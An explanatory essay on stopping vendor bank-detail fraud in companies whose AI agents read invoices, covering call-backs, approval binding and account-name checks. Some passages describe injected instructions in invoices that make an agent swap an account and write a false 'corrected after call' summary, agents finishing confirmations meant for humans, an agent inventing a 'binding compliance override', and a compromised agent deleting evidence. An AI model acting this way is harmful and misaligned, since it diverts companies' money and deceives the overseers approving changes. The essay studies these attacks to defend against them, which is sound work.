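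The treasurer had asked the right question, but her colleagues didn't tell her how they had reached the nonprofit or where they had found the contact. A company can avoid this by requiring whoever confirms a change to record who they spoke to, what number they called and where they got it. The approver can then check the number against the vendor record instead of relying on a colleague's assurance.

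### Where the contact details come from

A separate channel gives no protection if the attacker supplied the contact details. Wells Fargo's *Understand business email compromise fraud* describes an employee who received an email, apparently from a known supplier, asking for a change of bank account. On a busy day, he called the phone number in the email, heard the request confirmed, and made the change. His team wired $620,000 the next day. The real supplier called a week later to ask about its payment, and the company never recovered the money it had wired.

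The employee had switched from email to telephone, as is usually advised, but the fraudster had supplied the number. Wells Fargo therefore tells companies to call only numbers in their own system of record and to go through all the details on the call, including the account number. It is safer to have the supplier read out the account number than to read it to them, because someone who hears a number may agree without checking it.

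OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance chiefs, described a more elaborate attempt in September 2026. Someone claiming to be from a bookkeeping firm that collected payments for a supplier told a company that the supplier had changed banks. The firm had a professional-looking website. The sender included a letter from a bank, a forwarded email exchange in which the supplier seemed to approve the change, and a telephone number for one of the supplier's employees whom the company could call to verify it.

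The fraudsters also copied in two people from the supplier, using their real names and the supplier's real domain. But the supplier's addresses use a first initial and surname, and the fraudsters had used full first names, so neither copy was delivered. The failure notice that a non-existent address usually produces goes to the sender, in this case the fraudsters.

The company's staff had a rule to verify changes with a known contact. They replied and copied in the supplier's accounts address, which they already knew, and this exposed the fraud and stopped it. The message had offered several ways to check it, but all of them led to the fraudsters or to nobody. The story illustrates the second condition, but it is weak evidence of how common such attempts are because the newsletter's anonymous author heard it from a friend.

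The staff were also somewhat lucky, because adding the address to the existing thread showed the fraudsters that the company was checking, and they could have sent the supplier a reassuring explanation. Sending a new message only to the known contact avoids this.

Incoming calls don't satisfy the second condition either. In Portland's 2025 fraud, the impostor called the city's accounts department ten times, starting April 2, to ask about the payment. A caller who sounds confident and knows the invoice amount may be the person who stole the invoice. The employee has to hang up and dial the number on file.

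The second condition is too weak if taken literally. In the earlier example of the March and May letters, the telephone number predated the request for a new bank account but still belonged to the attacker. The number needs to predate the attacker's first message, and the company doesn't know when that was.

The company can deal with this by taking the number from a source that later letters can't alter, such as the signed contract, or by using a number its staff have already used to reach the supplier. The vendor record should also show when each contact detail last changed and who confirmed it. If the number changed two months ago based on an email, the caller should use the previous one. While an edit to contact details is on hold, the company should confirm it through the old contact. The Port of Seattle's auditors similarly recommended sending notice of an address change to both the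 old and the new address.

The vendor's record may also have no phone number. The Port's auditors examined the suppliers whose bank details had changed between January 2021 and late January 2022, a period with 263 such changes. Most of the records had no phone number, and only a few had an email address. An employee who has no number on record to call will be tempted to use the one in the email requesting the change. The Port has since made these contact details mandatory and programmed its accounting software to reject requests without them.

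### When the agent can answer

The third condition is new with AI agents. Companies give agents mailbox access to read invoices and write to suppliers, and the same access may let an agent complete a check meant for a person.

Circle warns its cryptocurrency wallet customers never to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their email account. Anyone who can read the inbox can use the emailed code to log in to the wallet and do anything with it, including changing the spending policies. Circle tells owners to enter the code themselves. The same problem arises with any record system that emails a code to an administrator whose mailbox an agent can read.

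The danger exists even without an attacker, because an agent may treat the code as one more step in a task it is trying to finish. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) found that agents able to read the owner's inbox often completed a confirmation meant for the human.

A company should send codes somewhere the agent cannot reach. A separate mailbox works if the agent has no access to it, but people tend to give the agent access later, forgetting that the mailbox receives codes. A prompt on the administrator's own phone is less exposed to that mistake, as long as the phone doesn't forward messages to a computer the agent uses.

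If the agent writes the question to the supplier, reads the answer and marks the change as confirmed, it can record a confirmation that the supplier never gave, even without access to the supplier's mailbox. It might accept a forged reply, for example, or treat "we have received your question" as a yes. The record system should send the question itself and accept the answer through a form that only the supplier receives, or an employee should read the reply.

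Call-backs need the same separation. An agent that prepares a call-back task for an employee might copy the phone number from the false letter, and the employee would then unknowingly call the criminal. The number should come directly from the protected field in the vendor record, which the agent can't edit. If the company uses a voice agent to make the calls, that agent should have no access to the original request.

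### Supplier portals and video calls

Some companies don't accept bank changes by email. Their suppliers log in to a portal, a website run for the company, and enter their new details there. This works only if the login belongs to the supplier, as Portland discovered in 2025.

After the emailed challenge went unanswered, the fraudster wrote to the city again. Staff told him to make the change himself in the supplier portal, which the city had introduced that month. The next day he replied that something had gone wrong and asked the city to resend a password reset link. ENR, citing a city attorney's affidavit, reports that the city sent the link to what appeared to be the same email address. The fraudster received it, logged in and added a new bank account. On March 21 the city sent $6.7 million to that account.

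Willamette Week's *City Recovers $6.7 Million From Scam That Targeted the Water Bureau* (2025) reported that Portland got its money back. This is probably the Oregon case in the FBI's annual report, although the FBI dates the transfer to April. The fraudster had failed to get past the city's simple email to the address on file, but he got into the more elaborate portal because staff would help someone who had lost his password. A password reset therefore needs the same checks as a bank-detail change.

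A video call does not always prevent fraud, even though the employee can see who is speaking. The best-known example is a fraud whose victim Fortune (2024) named as Arup, the British engineering and design firm. An employee in Hong Kong received an email, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune reports that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

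Everyone else on the call was fake. Police said the fraudsters had used publicly available video and audio to imitate the participants, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The fake participants were recorded in advance, so the employee never had a conversation with them. The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* adds that the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

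This case involved a false order from an executive rather than a bank-detail change, but it is still a test of video calls as confirmation. The person who sent the email also arranged the call, so the call failed the first two conditions, however convincing the faces were. Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud.

The Hong Kong police suggest asking the other person on a video call to turn their head or answer test questions. Either would have worked against a recording, but both are less reliable against software that generates a face during the call, because it can respond to such requests. The police also advise verifying by telephone. Checking where the call comes from is better than checking the picture, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the fakes have become.

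### How each channel holds up

The table compares these channels in four situations, on the assumption that an employee starts the check with the contact details in the vendor record, as a careful company would. The "confirming mailbox" is the mailbox where the paying company receives the supplier's answer or the owner's code.

| Channel | Spoofed sender | Hijacked vendor mailbox | Agent has access to the confirming mailbox | Contact details altered earlier |
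|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the supplier's contact on file | Stops the fraud | Fails if the contact uses that mailbox | Fails if the agent can record the answer | Fails if the email address is now the attacker's |
| Code emailed to the company's own account owner | Fails if the owner believes the request | Fails if the owner believes the request | Fails, because the agent can use the code | Fails if the owner believes the request |
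| Call-back | Stops the fraud | Stops the fraud | Stops the fraud if an employee calls and records the answer | Fails if the number is now the attacker's |
| Supplier portal | Stops the fraud unless staff give the impostor a login | Fails if that mailbox receives password resets | Stops the fraud unless the agent can issue logins | Fails if resets go to the attacker's address |
| Video call | Stops the fraud | Fails if the invitation goes to that mailbox | Stops the fraud if an employee attends and records the answer | Fails if the invitation goes to the attacker |

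The call-back does best because, if an employee handles it properly, it fails in only one of the four situations, when the contact details have been altered. Altered contact details can defeat every channel in the table, so adding more channels without protecting the contact fields does little to stop a patient attacker.

The call-back's advantage also depends on the telephone being separate from the mailbox. Many small suppliers use an internet telephone service managed through an online account. An attacker who can reset that account's password from the hijacked mailbox may be able to forward the supplier's calls to himself.

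### The NIST rule on email

NIST, the American standards agency, states in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) that "Email SHALL NOT be used for out-of-band authentication", which is one kind of out-of-band check. The reasons are that someone may be able to open the mailbox with only a password, intercept a message in transit or on a mail server along the way, or reroute it, for example by corrupting the directory that tells mail servers where to deliver a domain's mail.

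The rule covers login, where a person signs in to an online service and the service sends a secret to a device they registered earlier, usually a phone. Returning the secret shows that the person has the device. If the secret goes to a mailbox instead, returning it may only show that they know a second password. Someone who has stolen the first password may well have the second too, particularly if the victim uses the same one for both.

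Confirming a vendor's bank account is a different task because the company is asking another organisation whether a fact is true, and it already expects the person who answers to be at that organisation. The company also can't make every supplier register a device, as an online service can with its users. A company that emails its suppliers about bank changes is therefore not breaking the NIST rule, and the rule doesn't show that such emails are useless.

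NIST's reasons still apply, though, because all three involve ways an outsider could read or redirect the message. The first matches the hijacked mailboxes in the Port of Seattle frauds. The rule applies more directly to codes emailed to a company's own account owner, since those codes are meant to prove the user's identity. A company designing such a check should follow NIST and send the code to a registered device instead.

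NIST makes an exception for codes that validate an email address. A company can use one when it first registers a supplier, to check that the contact address works. This shows that somebody reads the mailbox, but not that the person works for the supplier.

The telephone is also vulnerable, because criminals can take over a number by moving it to a new SIM card or transferring it to another phone company. NIST permits codes sent by text message or call but restricts them, and advises services to look for signs such as a recent SIM change or number transfer. It also treats a change to a registered phone number as the registration of a new authenticator, with the checks that requires. Companies should treat changes to phone numbers in their vendor records the same way.

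NIST's guidelines allow two channels to end on the same device, provided the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. An AI agent that can read the mailbox and edit vendor records creates that kind of leak.

### The case for email

Despite these weaknesses, a company that has no confirmation process should start with email to the contact on file. Emailing the contact stops any fraudster who can imitate a supplier but can't read the supplier's mail, including one who has built a fake bookkeeping firm or hidden instructions in an invoice. It also catches an agent's mistake when it has put a genuine account in the wrong record. The record system can send the message automatically for every bank-detail change, in any time zone, and keep the reply as evidence.

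The confirmation message should be new, quote nothing from the request, and go to the address that was on file before any recent edit. It should ask the supplier to confirm the account and explain that the change will not take effect without an answer. Where possible, it should go to two people at the supplier, and a "no" from either should keep the hold in place. An attacker who controls one mailbox can answer yes from it but can't stop the second person from objecting.

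It is uncertain how much fraud confirming by email would prevent, because the public loss figures don't separate spoofed senders from hijacked mailboxes. It would prevent most of the fraud if most attackers only spoof, but much less if hijacking is common. The Port of Seattle frauds show that an attacker can hijack the mailboxes of two of a customer's suppliers within about two months.

For a large payee such as the $48,000 supplier, email should therefore only be the first step. An employee should also call a number from the contract or from an earlier genuine conversation, ask the supplier to read out the new account number, and record who answered. After its losses, the Port of Seattle went further and required two separate calls by different teams for every new or changed bank account. Two calls may be excessive for small suppliers, since each takes staff time. Some companies may need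 at least the first call to keep their insurance coverage. OnlyCFO warns that an insurer can refuse to cover a diverted payment if staff didn't verify the instructions independently, for instance by calling a known number.

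## What an administrator's approval can establish

Somebody at the paying company has to release the hold, whatever the supplier answers. Usually an administrator or finance manager opens a list of pending changes and clicks "approve" or "reject". Approval shows that the company consents to the change, but not that the supplier owns the new account. Anyone who later finds the approval on file may mistake it for proof of ownership.

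### Authority and knowledge

An administrator can say with authority whether company policy allows a change, whether the request came by the prescribed route, and whether an employee made the call-back, because the company sets those rules and keeps those records. She usually has no independent knowledge of who owns a bank account, since that information belongs to a bank and another business. In the $48,000 example, she can see that the new account number differs from the old one, but knowing the old number doesn't help her determine who owns the new account.

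Reading the paperwork closely may not help her either. Suppose that 2 per cent of the bank-detail changes that reach her are false, and that criminals' letters look as convincing as genuine ones. A convincing letter is then equally likely in both cases, so after reading it she should still put the risk at 2 per cent. A call-back does change the odds, because a real supplier gives different answers in the two cases. Say that callers get a confirmation for 95 per cent of genuine changes and, through error or a hijacked telephone line, for 2 per cent of false ones. The risk that a confirmed change is false is then

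0.02 × 0.02 / (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.95),

or about one in 2,300. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any others. An approver's judgement lowers the risk only if it rests on something that would have looked different had the change been false.

An administrator can catch some bad changes without outside evidence. She is most likely to catch those caused by an injected instruction with no supporting request. If an agent replaces a supplier's account because of text hidden in a routine invoice, an administrator who asks to see the supplier's request will find that there isn't one. She may also catch an agent's mistake by noticing that the letter requesting the change came from a company with a slightly different name. She is least likely to catch a false request that looks ordinary, where the letter names the right supplier and arrived by the usual route.

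The administrator can also check the company's own data. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, Jonathan Marks, a forensic accountant at BDO, advises companies to scan their vendor records for warning signs, such as two supposed vendors with the same bank account. If the new account already appears in another supplier's record, she has a reason to reject the change that doesn't depend on the letter. If the account doesn't appear there, she has learned little, because a criminal can open a new one.

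### Separating the maker from the checker

Many finance departments do not let the person who enters a change approve it, a rule known as maker-checker. It is one form of separation of duties, which divides a transaction among several people so that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice to both commit a fraud and conceal it. For example, one employee might maintain vendor records, another approve invoices, a third release payments and a fourth compare the bank statements with the books.

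When an AI agent enters a bank-detail change, the agent is the maker, but the company still has to decide which human may act as checker. Suppose a clerk believes a false letter and tells the agent to update the record. The agent submits the change under its own account and the clerk approves it, so one person has made the same decision twice. The company should therefore treat whoever gave the agent the task as a maker too, and bar them from approving the change. To enforce this, the system has to record who gave the agent the task. If the agent picks up letters from a shared mailbox by itself, any authorised person who hasn't already vouched for the letter can be the checker.

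Another AI agent could do the checking at little cost and at night, but the same false letter could deceive both agents, and the first agent can mislead the second. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports experiments in which one agent tried to get another to approve something. In the tests of deception, the approving agent consented in 27 per cent of conversations with no false claim, 40 per cent of those in which the other agent lied and kept quiet about it afterwards, and 44 per cent of those in which it lied and acknowledged the lie when reporting on itself. In one of the lies, the agent claimed to be forwarding a "binding compliance override" from the data protection officer, though no such override existed.

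The gap doesn't prove that the lies led to the approvals. Models made false statements in 29 to 99 per cent of their conversations, and those that lied more often may also have been more persuasive in other ways. But the result gives a company little reason to let one agent release another's changes. A second agent is more useful if it reads different material, such as the contract and the payment history but not the letter, and if it can hold a change but not release it.

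### When the agent writes the summary

Administrators with many changes to review want a short explanation of each, and the agent that proposed a change can easily write one. Suppose the planted text in the $48,000 example contains instructions to replace the account and to describe the edit as a typing correction that the supplier confirmed by telephone. The administrator reads "Account number corrected after call with supplier". Corrections are routine, so she approves the change without seeing the planted text or knowing that the explanation came from the attacker.

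Opening the original invoice may not expose this, because an attacker can make the planted text white on a white page, where the agent can read it but the administrator can't see it. A better safeguard is to check the agent's account against other records. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of dishonesty, compares an agent's report to its user with a time-ordered record of what the agent observed and did. A company could likewise check its telephone log for the call mentioned in the summary. At the least, the administrator should get the old and new values from the record system, and the note of any call-back from the employee who made the call.

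Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often people notice when a compromised agent deceives them. They built nine simulated tasks, each with an agent that an attack had already turned against its user, and gave three tasks to each of 303 people recruited through an online service. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate with the help of an agent that had read a hidden instruction in a CV. In another, they handled email with an agent that leaked information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work and asked only afterwards whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

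Participants also received one of three kinds of warning. Of those who saw a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed something odd, even though Li and colleagues counted "unsure" as noticing. The figure was 20 per cent with a reminder beside each agent response, and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Just 2.7 per cent, apparently of those who saw only the disclaimer, could identify the attack.

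These percentages probably count tasks, not people. The paper's tables list 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, as having noticed an attack, which is about what one would expect if each person had three chances. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, about 100 each in the design but 183, 60 and 60 in the results, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain. Because every task contained an attack, the study couldn't measure how often people would suspect an honest agent. None of the tasks involved vendor payments, and participants had none of their own or their employer's money at stake. A real administrator has more reason to check carefully, but she has also seen hundreds of harmless changes, which may make her less alert.

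The differences between tasks are more informative for bank-detail changes. The interrupting alert raised detection from 9.8 to 50 per cent when the agent was searching the web and from 6.3 to 40 per cent when it was writing cover letters. Detection rose only from 9.3 to 15 per cent in the email task and from 7.9 to 15 per cent in a travel-booking task. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, because people can judge a letter or a search result at a glance, but not an itinerary or the authenticity of an email. A new account number is even harder to check, because nothing on the screen shows whose it is. Software also has to detect a problem before it can show an alert, and it may not flag a plausible account number with a plausible explanation.

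Technical skill did not protect participants. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, people with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed attacks at a rate of 6.8 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for everyone else. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise can make people more vulnerable, but the gap is too small to support that conclusion. The result suggests that a company shouldn't count on its systems administrator to spot a deceptive summary just because they understand the software.

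### Two records of failed approval

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018) investigated whether nine listed companies that had fallen for fraudulent emails had broken the law by keeping inadequate controls. Each lost at least $1 million, and together they lost nearly $100 million. The law firm Sidley's *SEC Cautions Public Companies to Address Cyber Threats* (2018) reports that all nine already required set levels of authorisation for payment requests, management approval for outgoing wires, and verification of any change to vendor data.

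Some of the criminals posed as suppliers, writing from the suppliers' hijacked mailboxes. According to Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, the criminals first corresponded with procurement staff and learned about real orders and invoices. They then asked these employees to start a change of bank details, attaching doctored invoices that showed the new account. Procurement staff passed the details to the accounting staff who maintained the vendor records, and the companies paid into it.

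Two departments had therefore handled each change. The accounting staff had a request from a colleague they could trust and an invoice that matched a real order. These were good evidence that the company owed the money, but not of where the supplier banked. Neither department checked the new details with the supplier by phone or through any other channel outside the hijacked mailbox. According to a passage of the SEC's report that First Reference quotes, one company paid eight invoices totalling $1.5 million over several months and discovered the fraud only when the real vendor complained about overdue bills.

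The SEC partly blamed employees who didn't understand the controls or missed signs that the emails were unreliable. That is fair, since the companies already had a rule about verifying vendor changes. Another likely reason is that each employee took the previous one's involvement as a sign that somebody had checked. A procurement officer who forwards a new account number may think they are just passing on a message, while the colleague who receives it thinks procurement is vouching for the number.

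In other cases the criminals posed as executives, and the companies' staff sometimes also made mistakes about who could authorise payments. One accounting employee misread his company's table of approval limits and thought he had the chief financial officer's authority. Another got around a rule requiring two people to authorise each wire by telling unqualified subordinates to sign. Chabinsky, Rutta and colleagues (2018), in *Stop Payment*, add that many employees didn't question the fraudulent requests, even when these were clearly outside their jobs. The companies later tightened their payment authorisations and their verification of vendor changes.

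Baltimore's loss in 2025 shows what happens without such a rule. According to Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025), a fraudster posing as a city supplier got into the supplier's account in Workday, a system for finance and personnel records. He tricked accounts payable employees into changing the supplier's bank details, and the city sent two payments totaling more than $1.5 million to an account he controlled. The city had already lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to fake-vendor schemes in 2019 and 2022.

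The accounts payable staff had the authority to make this change. A request tied to the supplier's own Workday account would also have appeared to come through the proper channel, so an approver who checked only the channel would have approved it. Nobody checked whether the person using that account worked for the supplier. The city's Inspector General found that accounts payable lacked internal policies and procedures for verifying vendors, so an additional signature from the same department could not have shown that any such procedure had been followed.

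### Whether two approvers are better than one

The usual remedy after such a loss is to require another approver. Journal of Accountancy recommends a second review to make it harder for an employee to divert payments and to give some protection against persuasive outsiders. A second review does hinder a dishonest employee, who would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. How well it protects against outsiders depends on what the second reviewer looks at.

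The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied a similar question in aviation, where two pilots monitor the same instruments. They examined automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out, and a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary information. An administrator who approves a false change to a vendor's record on the agent's recommendation would be making a commission error.

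In one of the report's experiments, 80 students worked alone on a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the other instruments were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 out of six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Overall, the students with the aid still gave more correct responses, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

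In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to announce (omission errors) and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

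The experiment is a reason not to rely on the number of approvers alone, but finance departments differ from cockpits. Crew members watch the same display together, whereas two approvers usually act in turn, and the second knows that the first has already said yes, which could make matters worse. The simulated instruments also showed the right answer, so a vigilant crew member could have found it. An approver who has only a false letter and an agent's summary has nothing reliable to check. The experiment also didn't find a difference between crews and individuals, but that doesn't show that none exists.

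The best argument for a second approver is that Skitka's crews had the same information, while two people who consult different sources do more than repeat one check. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of false requests come with documents nobody could tell from genuine ones, and that an approver misses 30 per cent of the others. One approver lets through 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72 per cent. A second approver who reads the same documents, and whose errors on the detectable requests are independent of the first's, reduces this only to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3², or about 64 per cent. Five approvers would still let through just over 60 per cent. If the company instead keeps one approver and adds a call-back that stops nine in ten of the false requests the approver lets through, only about 7 per cent succeed.

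A company with two people available should give them different jobs. One can call the vendor back and record the call. The other can compare that record with the proposed change and have the authority to release the hold. If one reports to the other, the junior may hesitate to object, so the person who releases the change shouldn't be able to order the other to confirm it.

### Asking the bank whose account it is

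The company can also get evidence from the bank that holds the new account. In an account-name check, the payer submits the account number and the expected holder's name. The payer's bank forwards both to the bank that holds the account, which compares the name with its records and replies within seconds. The usual replies are a match, a close match, no match, or unable to check. After a close match, the payer normally sees the name on the account.

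Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer this service, called Verification of Payee, free for euro transfers. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until July 2027. The UK's Confirmation of Payee began in 2020 with the largest banking groups and later spread to most others. Both services report the result to the payer but do not block the payment, so a company can still send money after a "no match".

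A match shows that the account holder's name is the one the payer submitted. In the $48,000 example, this would stop an attacker who supplied an account in his own name or a hired accomplice's. It would also usually reveal that an agent had entered one supplier's account in another's record, unless the names were very similar. The check doesn't show that the supplier asked for the change. A criminal can register a company with nearly the same name and open an account for it, or a supplier's employee can open an account in the supplier's name and keep the money.

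The result also depends on where the submitted name comes from. Suppose the false letter announces a merger and gives a new company name and a new account. If the agent copies both into the check, the bank compares the attacker's chosen name with the attacker's account and correctly reports a match. The record system should take the name from the signed contract or from the vendor record as it stood before the request, and it should hold any change of name together with the change of account.

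Genuine suppliers sometimes fail the check. A business may trade under one name and bank under another, or ask customers to pay a factor, whose name is on the account. Some payment firms collect money for many businesses in a single account. A "no match" is therefore a reason to keep the hold and call the supplier, not proof of fraud. Portland's treasurer noticed such a mismatch in 2022 but accepted her colleagues' assurances. The company should accept an explanation only from the supplier, through a call-back.

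The check also has gaps in timing and coverage. Companies usually pay suppliers in batches, and EU rules let a business opt out of the check when it submits many payments together. The British requirement covers Faster Payments and CHAPS, but many companies pay their suppliers in bulk through a third system, Bacs. Neither scheme covers a dollar payment between two American banks, so a company has to rely on commercial services for those. Even when the check runs on payment day, a warning about one line among hundreds comes late and may reach a treasury employee who has never seen the letter. It is better to run the check while the bank-detail change is still on hold, if the company's bank or payment provider allows this without a payment, and to show the result to the person who decides whether to release the change.

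## Tying the approval to the exact change

The supplier's confirmation and a matching account name are evidence about one account number. If the record system then applies a different number, a criminal's account can end up in the vendor record even though the approver checked carefully and decided correctly. Binding prevents this by making an approval valid only for the exact change the approver saw.

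### A tool, a description or an exact change

Suppose the $48,000 supplier really is changing banks. Its old account ends in 1183 and its new one in 4471, and an employee has confirmed the new number by phone. But the agent has read a false letter and will try to enter a criminal's account, which ends in 9026. Whether the agent succeeds depends on what the administrator approves.

If she approves a tool, for instance by allowing the agent's next edit to vendor records, the agent can enter 9026 or edit a different supplier, because her permission names neither a supplier nor an account.

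If she approves a description of the action, such as "update the supplier's bank details", the software may be able to confine the agent to the right supplier, but the description fits account 9026 as well as 4471.

When an approver approves an exact change, the approval covers one vendor record, the old account, the new account and the effective date. The record system can compare each of these with what the agent submits and reject the change if any of them differs.

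*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a similar difference mathematically. The paper models an assistant that repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply that its user, Alice, has approved, and sends that reply. The assistant also holds private data that its task never requires it to send. An attacker sends an email instructing the assistant to send that data, and a monitor outside the AI model allows or blocks each message.

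In one version, Alice's approval covers the sending tool, so the monitor allows the next message whatever it contains. If the model follows the attacker's instructions after Alice approves her reply but before sending it, the attacker receives the private data. The attack also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's own reply.

In the other version, the approval covers one message with exactly the text Alice approved. An injected instruction can at most cause that text to be sent early. Dongol proves that every approved reply is eventually sent and that nothing else is, however the attacker words the instructions to send messages, as long as the model eventually stops obeying them. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. The one small remaining leak is that an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data is identical to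 Alice's reply.

The theorems cover data leaks but not attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as a false change to bank details. They therefore apply to vendor records only by analogy, but the same reasoning holds, because a monitor that compares every value with the approved one can't let an unapproved value through.

Like the argument for a hold, the proof assumes that the agent can't bypass the monitor and that the attacker can't write the approval. Binding also doesn't correct a wrong decision. If the false letter convinces the administrator to approve 9026, the system applies 9026.

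### The approval record

To enforce binding, the record system needs a record of what the administrator approved. The table lists the fields that record should contain, with invented values for the $48,000 supplier.

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 7731 | An old approval releases a new request |
| Vendor record number | 20815 | The account goes into the record of a supplier with a similar name |
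| Old account | Full number ending in 1183 | The approval overwrites a more recent change |
| New account, with bank, country and holder's name | Full number ending in 4471 | The agent substitutes another account |
| Effective date | 1 June | The change takes effect before the company expects it |
| Source document | The supplier's letter, as received | Nobody can establish later which letter the approver saw |
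| Evidence | Call-back note and account-name result | The approval survives after someone withdraws the evidence |
| Decision | Approver, time and expiry | Nobody is accountable, or a forgotten approval stays usable |

The system can detect later alterations by computing a fingerprint of these fields, apart from the decision itself. A fingerprint, also called a cryptographic hash, is a short value that a standard function such as SHA-256 calculates from any amount of data. Changing a single digit of the data produces a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same one. The check works as follows:

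1. When the administrator opens the request, the record system makes a fixed copy of the fields, computes its fingerprint *h*₁, and builds her screen from that copy.
2. When she approves, the system saves *h*₁ with her decision in a place where the agent cannot write.
3. Immediately before updating the vendor record, the system reads the fields of the pending request again and computes a second fingerprint, *h*₂.
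4. It makes the change only if *h*₂ = *h*₁, the approval is unexpired and unused, and the vendor record still contains the old account. In the same database operation, it marks the approval as used.

The last step has to be a single operation because two copies of the request could otherwise run at the same moment and both use the same approval. The fields also need a fixed format. An account number typed with spaces has a different fingerprint from the same number without them, so without a fixed format the system would reject genuine changes. Joining the fields without clear boundaries could let a changed request match the approval, since "12" followed by "34" produces the same string as "123" followed by "4".

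A fingerprint contains no secret, so anyone who can write to both the pending request and the approval record can replace the account and compute a matching fingerprint. If the administrator approves on a separate device, such as her phone, the device can add a digital signature, which the agent can't forge without the key stored there. Within one database, the system could compare the fields directly instead of using a fingerprint. The fingerprint is most useful when the approval has to pass between systems.

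### Why a later edit must void the approval

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) cites research on AI coding tools showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software executes. The paper recommends checking again whenever the details change after review.

A vendor record can have the same gap. Suppose the administrator approves the account ending in 4471 at 10:20, and the change is due to take effect on 1 June. At 10:30 the agent reads the false letter, which is written as a correction, and edits the pending request so that the new account ends in 9026. If the approval is tied only to the request number, 7731, the system will enter the criminal's account on 1 June, and the log will show that she approved it. With the fingerprint check, *h*₂ doesn't match *h*₁, so the change stays on hold and returns to her queue.

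A company shouldn't exempt small corrections, such as a single mistyped digit, to avoid asking the administrator twice. One digit can separate two customers' accounts, and software can't tell from the edit alone whether it corrects a mistake or redirects the money. The call-back doesn't cover the edited number because the supplier confirmed a different one, so an employee should call again before the administrator decides.

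Evidence can change too. If the supplier phones to say that it never requested a new account, the employee withdraws the call-back note. That withdrawal should void the approval even though the account number is the same.

Limiting each approval to one use prevents it from being reused after the supplier's details change again. Suppose the supplier moves to a third bank next year and closes the 4471 account. An agent that then finds the old letter and resubmits it shouldn't be able to reuse the original approval.

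### The precedent in online banking

Banks already use binding for payments. When a customer in the EU pays somebody online, the bank normally has to verify the customer with at least two factors, such as a password and a phone, and this generates an authentication code. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee, link the code to both, and void the code if either changes. A code for sending €500 to a plumber can't be used to send €5,000 or to pay anyone else. The bank must also protect the payment details shown to the payer from tampering, and under Article 4 it may accept each code only once.

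The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. According to the recital reproduced by EU Monitor, banks can use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, some hardware devices accept only digits, so they can't calculate a code over a full IBAN, which contains letters. A company's fingerprint should cover the whole account number, because the approval isn't tied to any character the fingerprint omits.

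Payment codes would not protect the $48,000 once the false account is in the vendor record. On payment day the company instructs its bank to pay the account ending in 9026, and the code correctly matches that instruction. For a batch of payments, Article 5 links the code to the total amount and the specified payees, but the false account is already in the batch. The company needs to tie approval to the exact account details earlier, when somebody edits the vendor record.

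Article 13 of the same regulation covers bank customers' lists of trusted payees, which are closer to vendor records. A bank may skip the two-factor check for payments to anyone on the list, but it must carry out the check whenever the customer creates or amends the list. Vendor records involve the same trade-off, because a company checks an account once and then pays it for years.

Article 5 requires the link to amount and payee for payments, but Article 13 doesn't repeat it for edits to the list. A company that copied only Article 13 would know that its real administrator had logged in, but could still apply a bank account she hadn't seen. Article 17 lets banks skip the two-factor check for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities accept that these are at least as secure, so a finance department can't assume that its supplier payments go through the consumer process.

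### Confirming an altered account number

Binding controls what the system does with an approval, but it can't make the approver read the details. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people read them. Participants made transfers in a simulated online bank. For each transfer, the bank texted them the transaction details and a one-time code, which they copied to the website to confirm.

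In some transfers, the researchers simulated an attack that changed the destination account after the participant had entered it. The text message then showed the altered number. Participants could stop the attack by comparing that number with the account they wanted to pay before copying the code.

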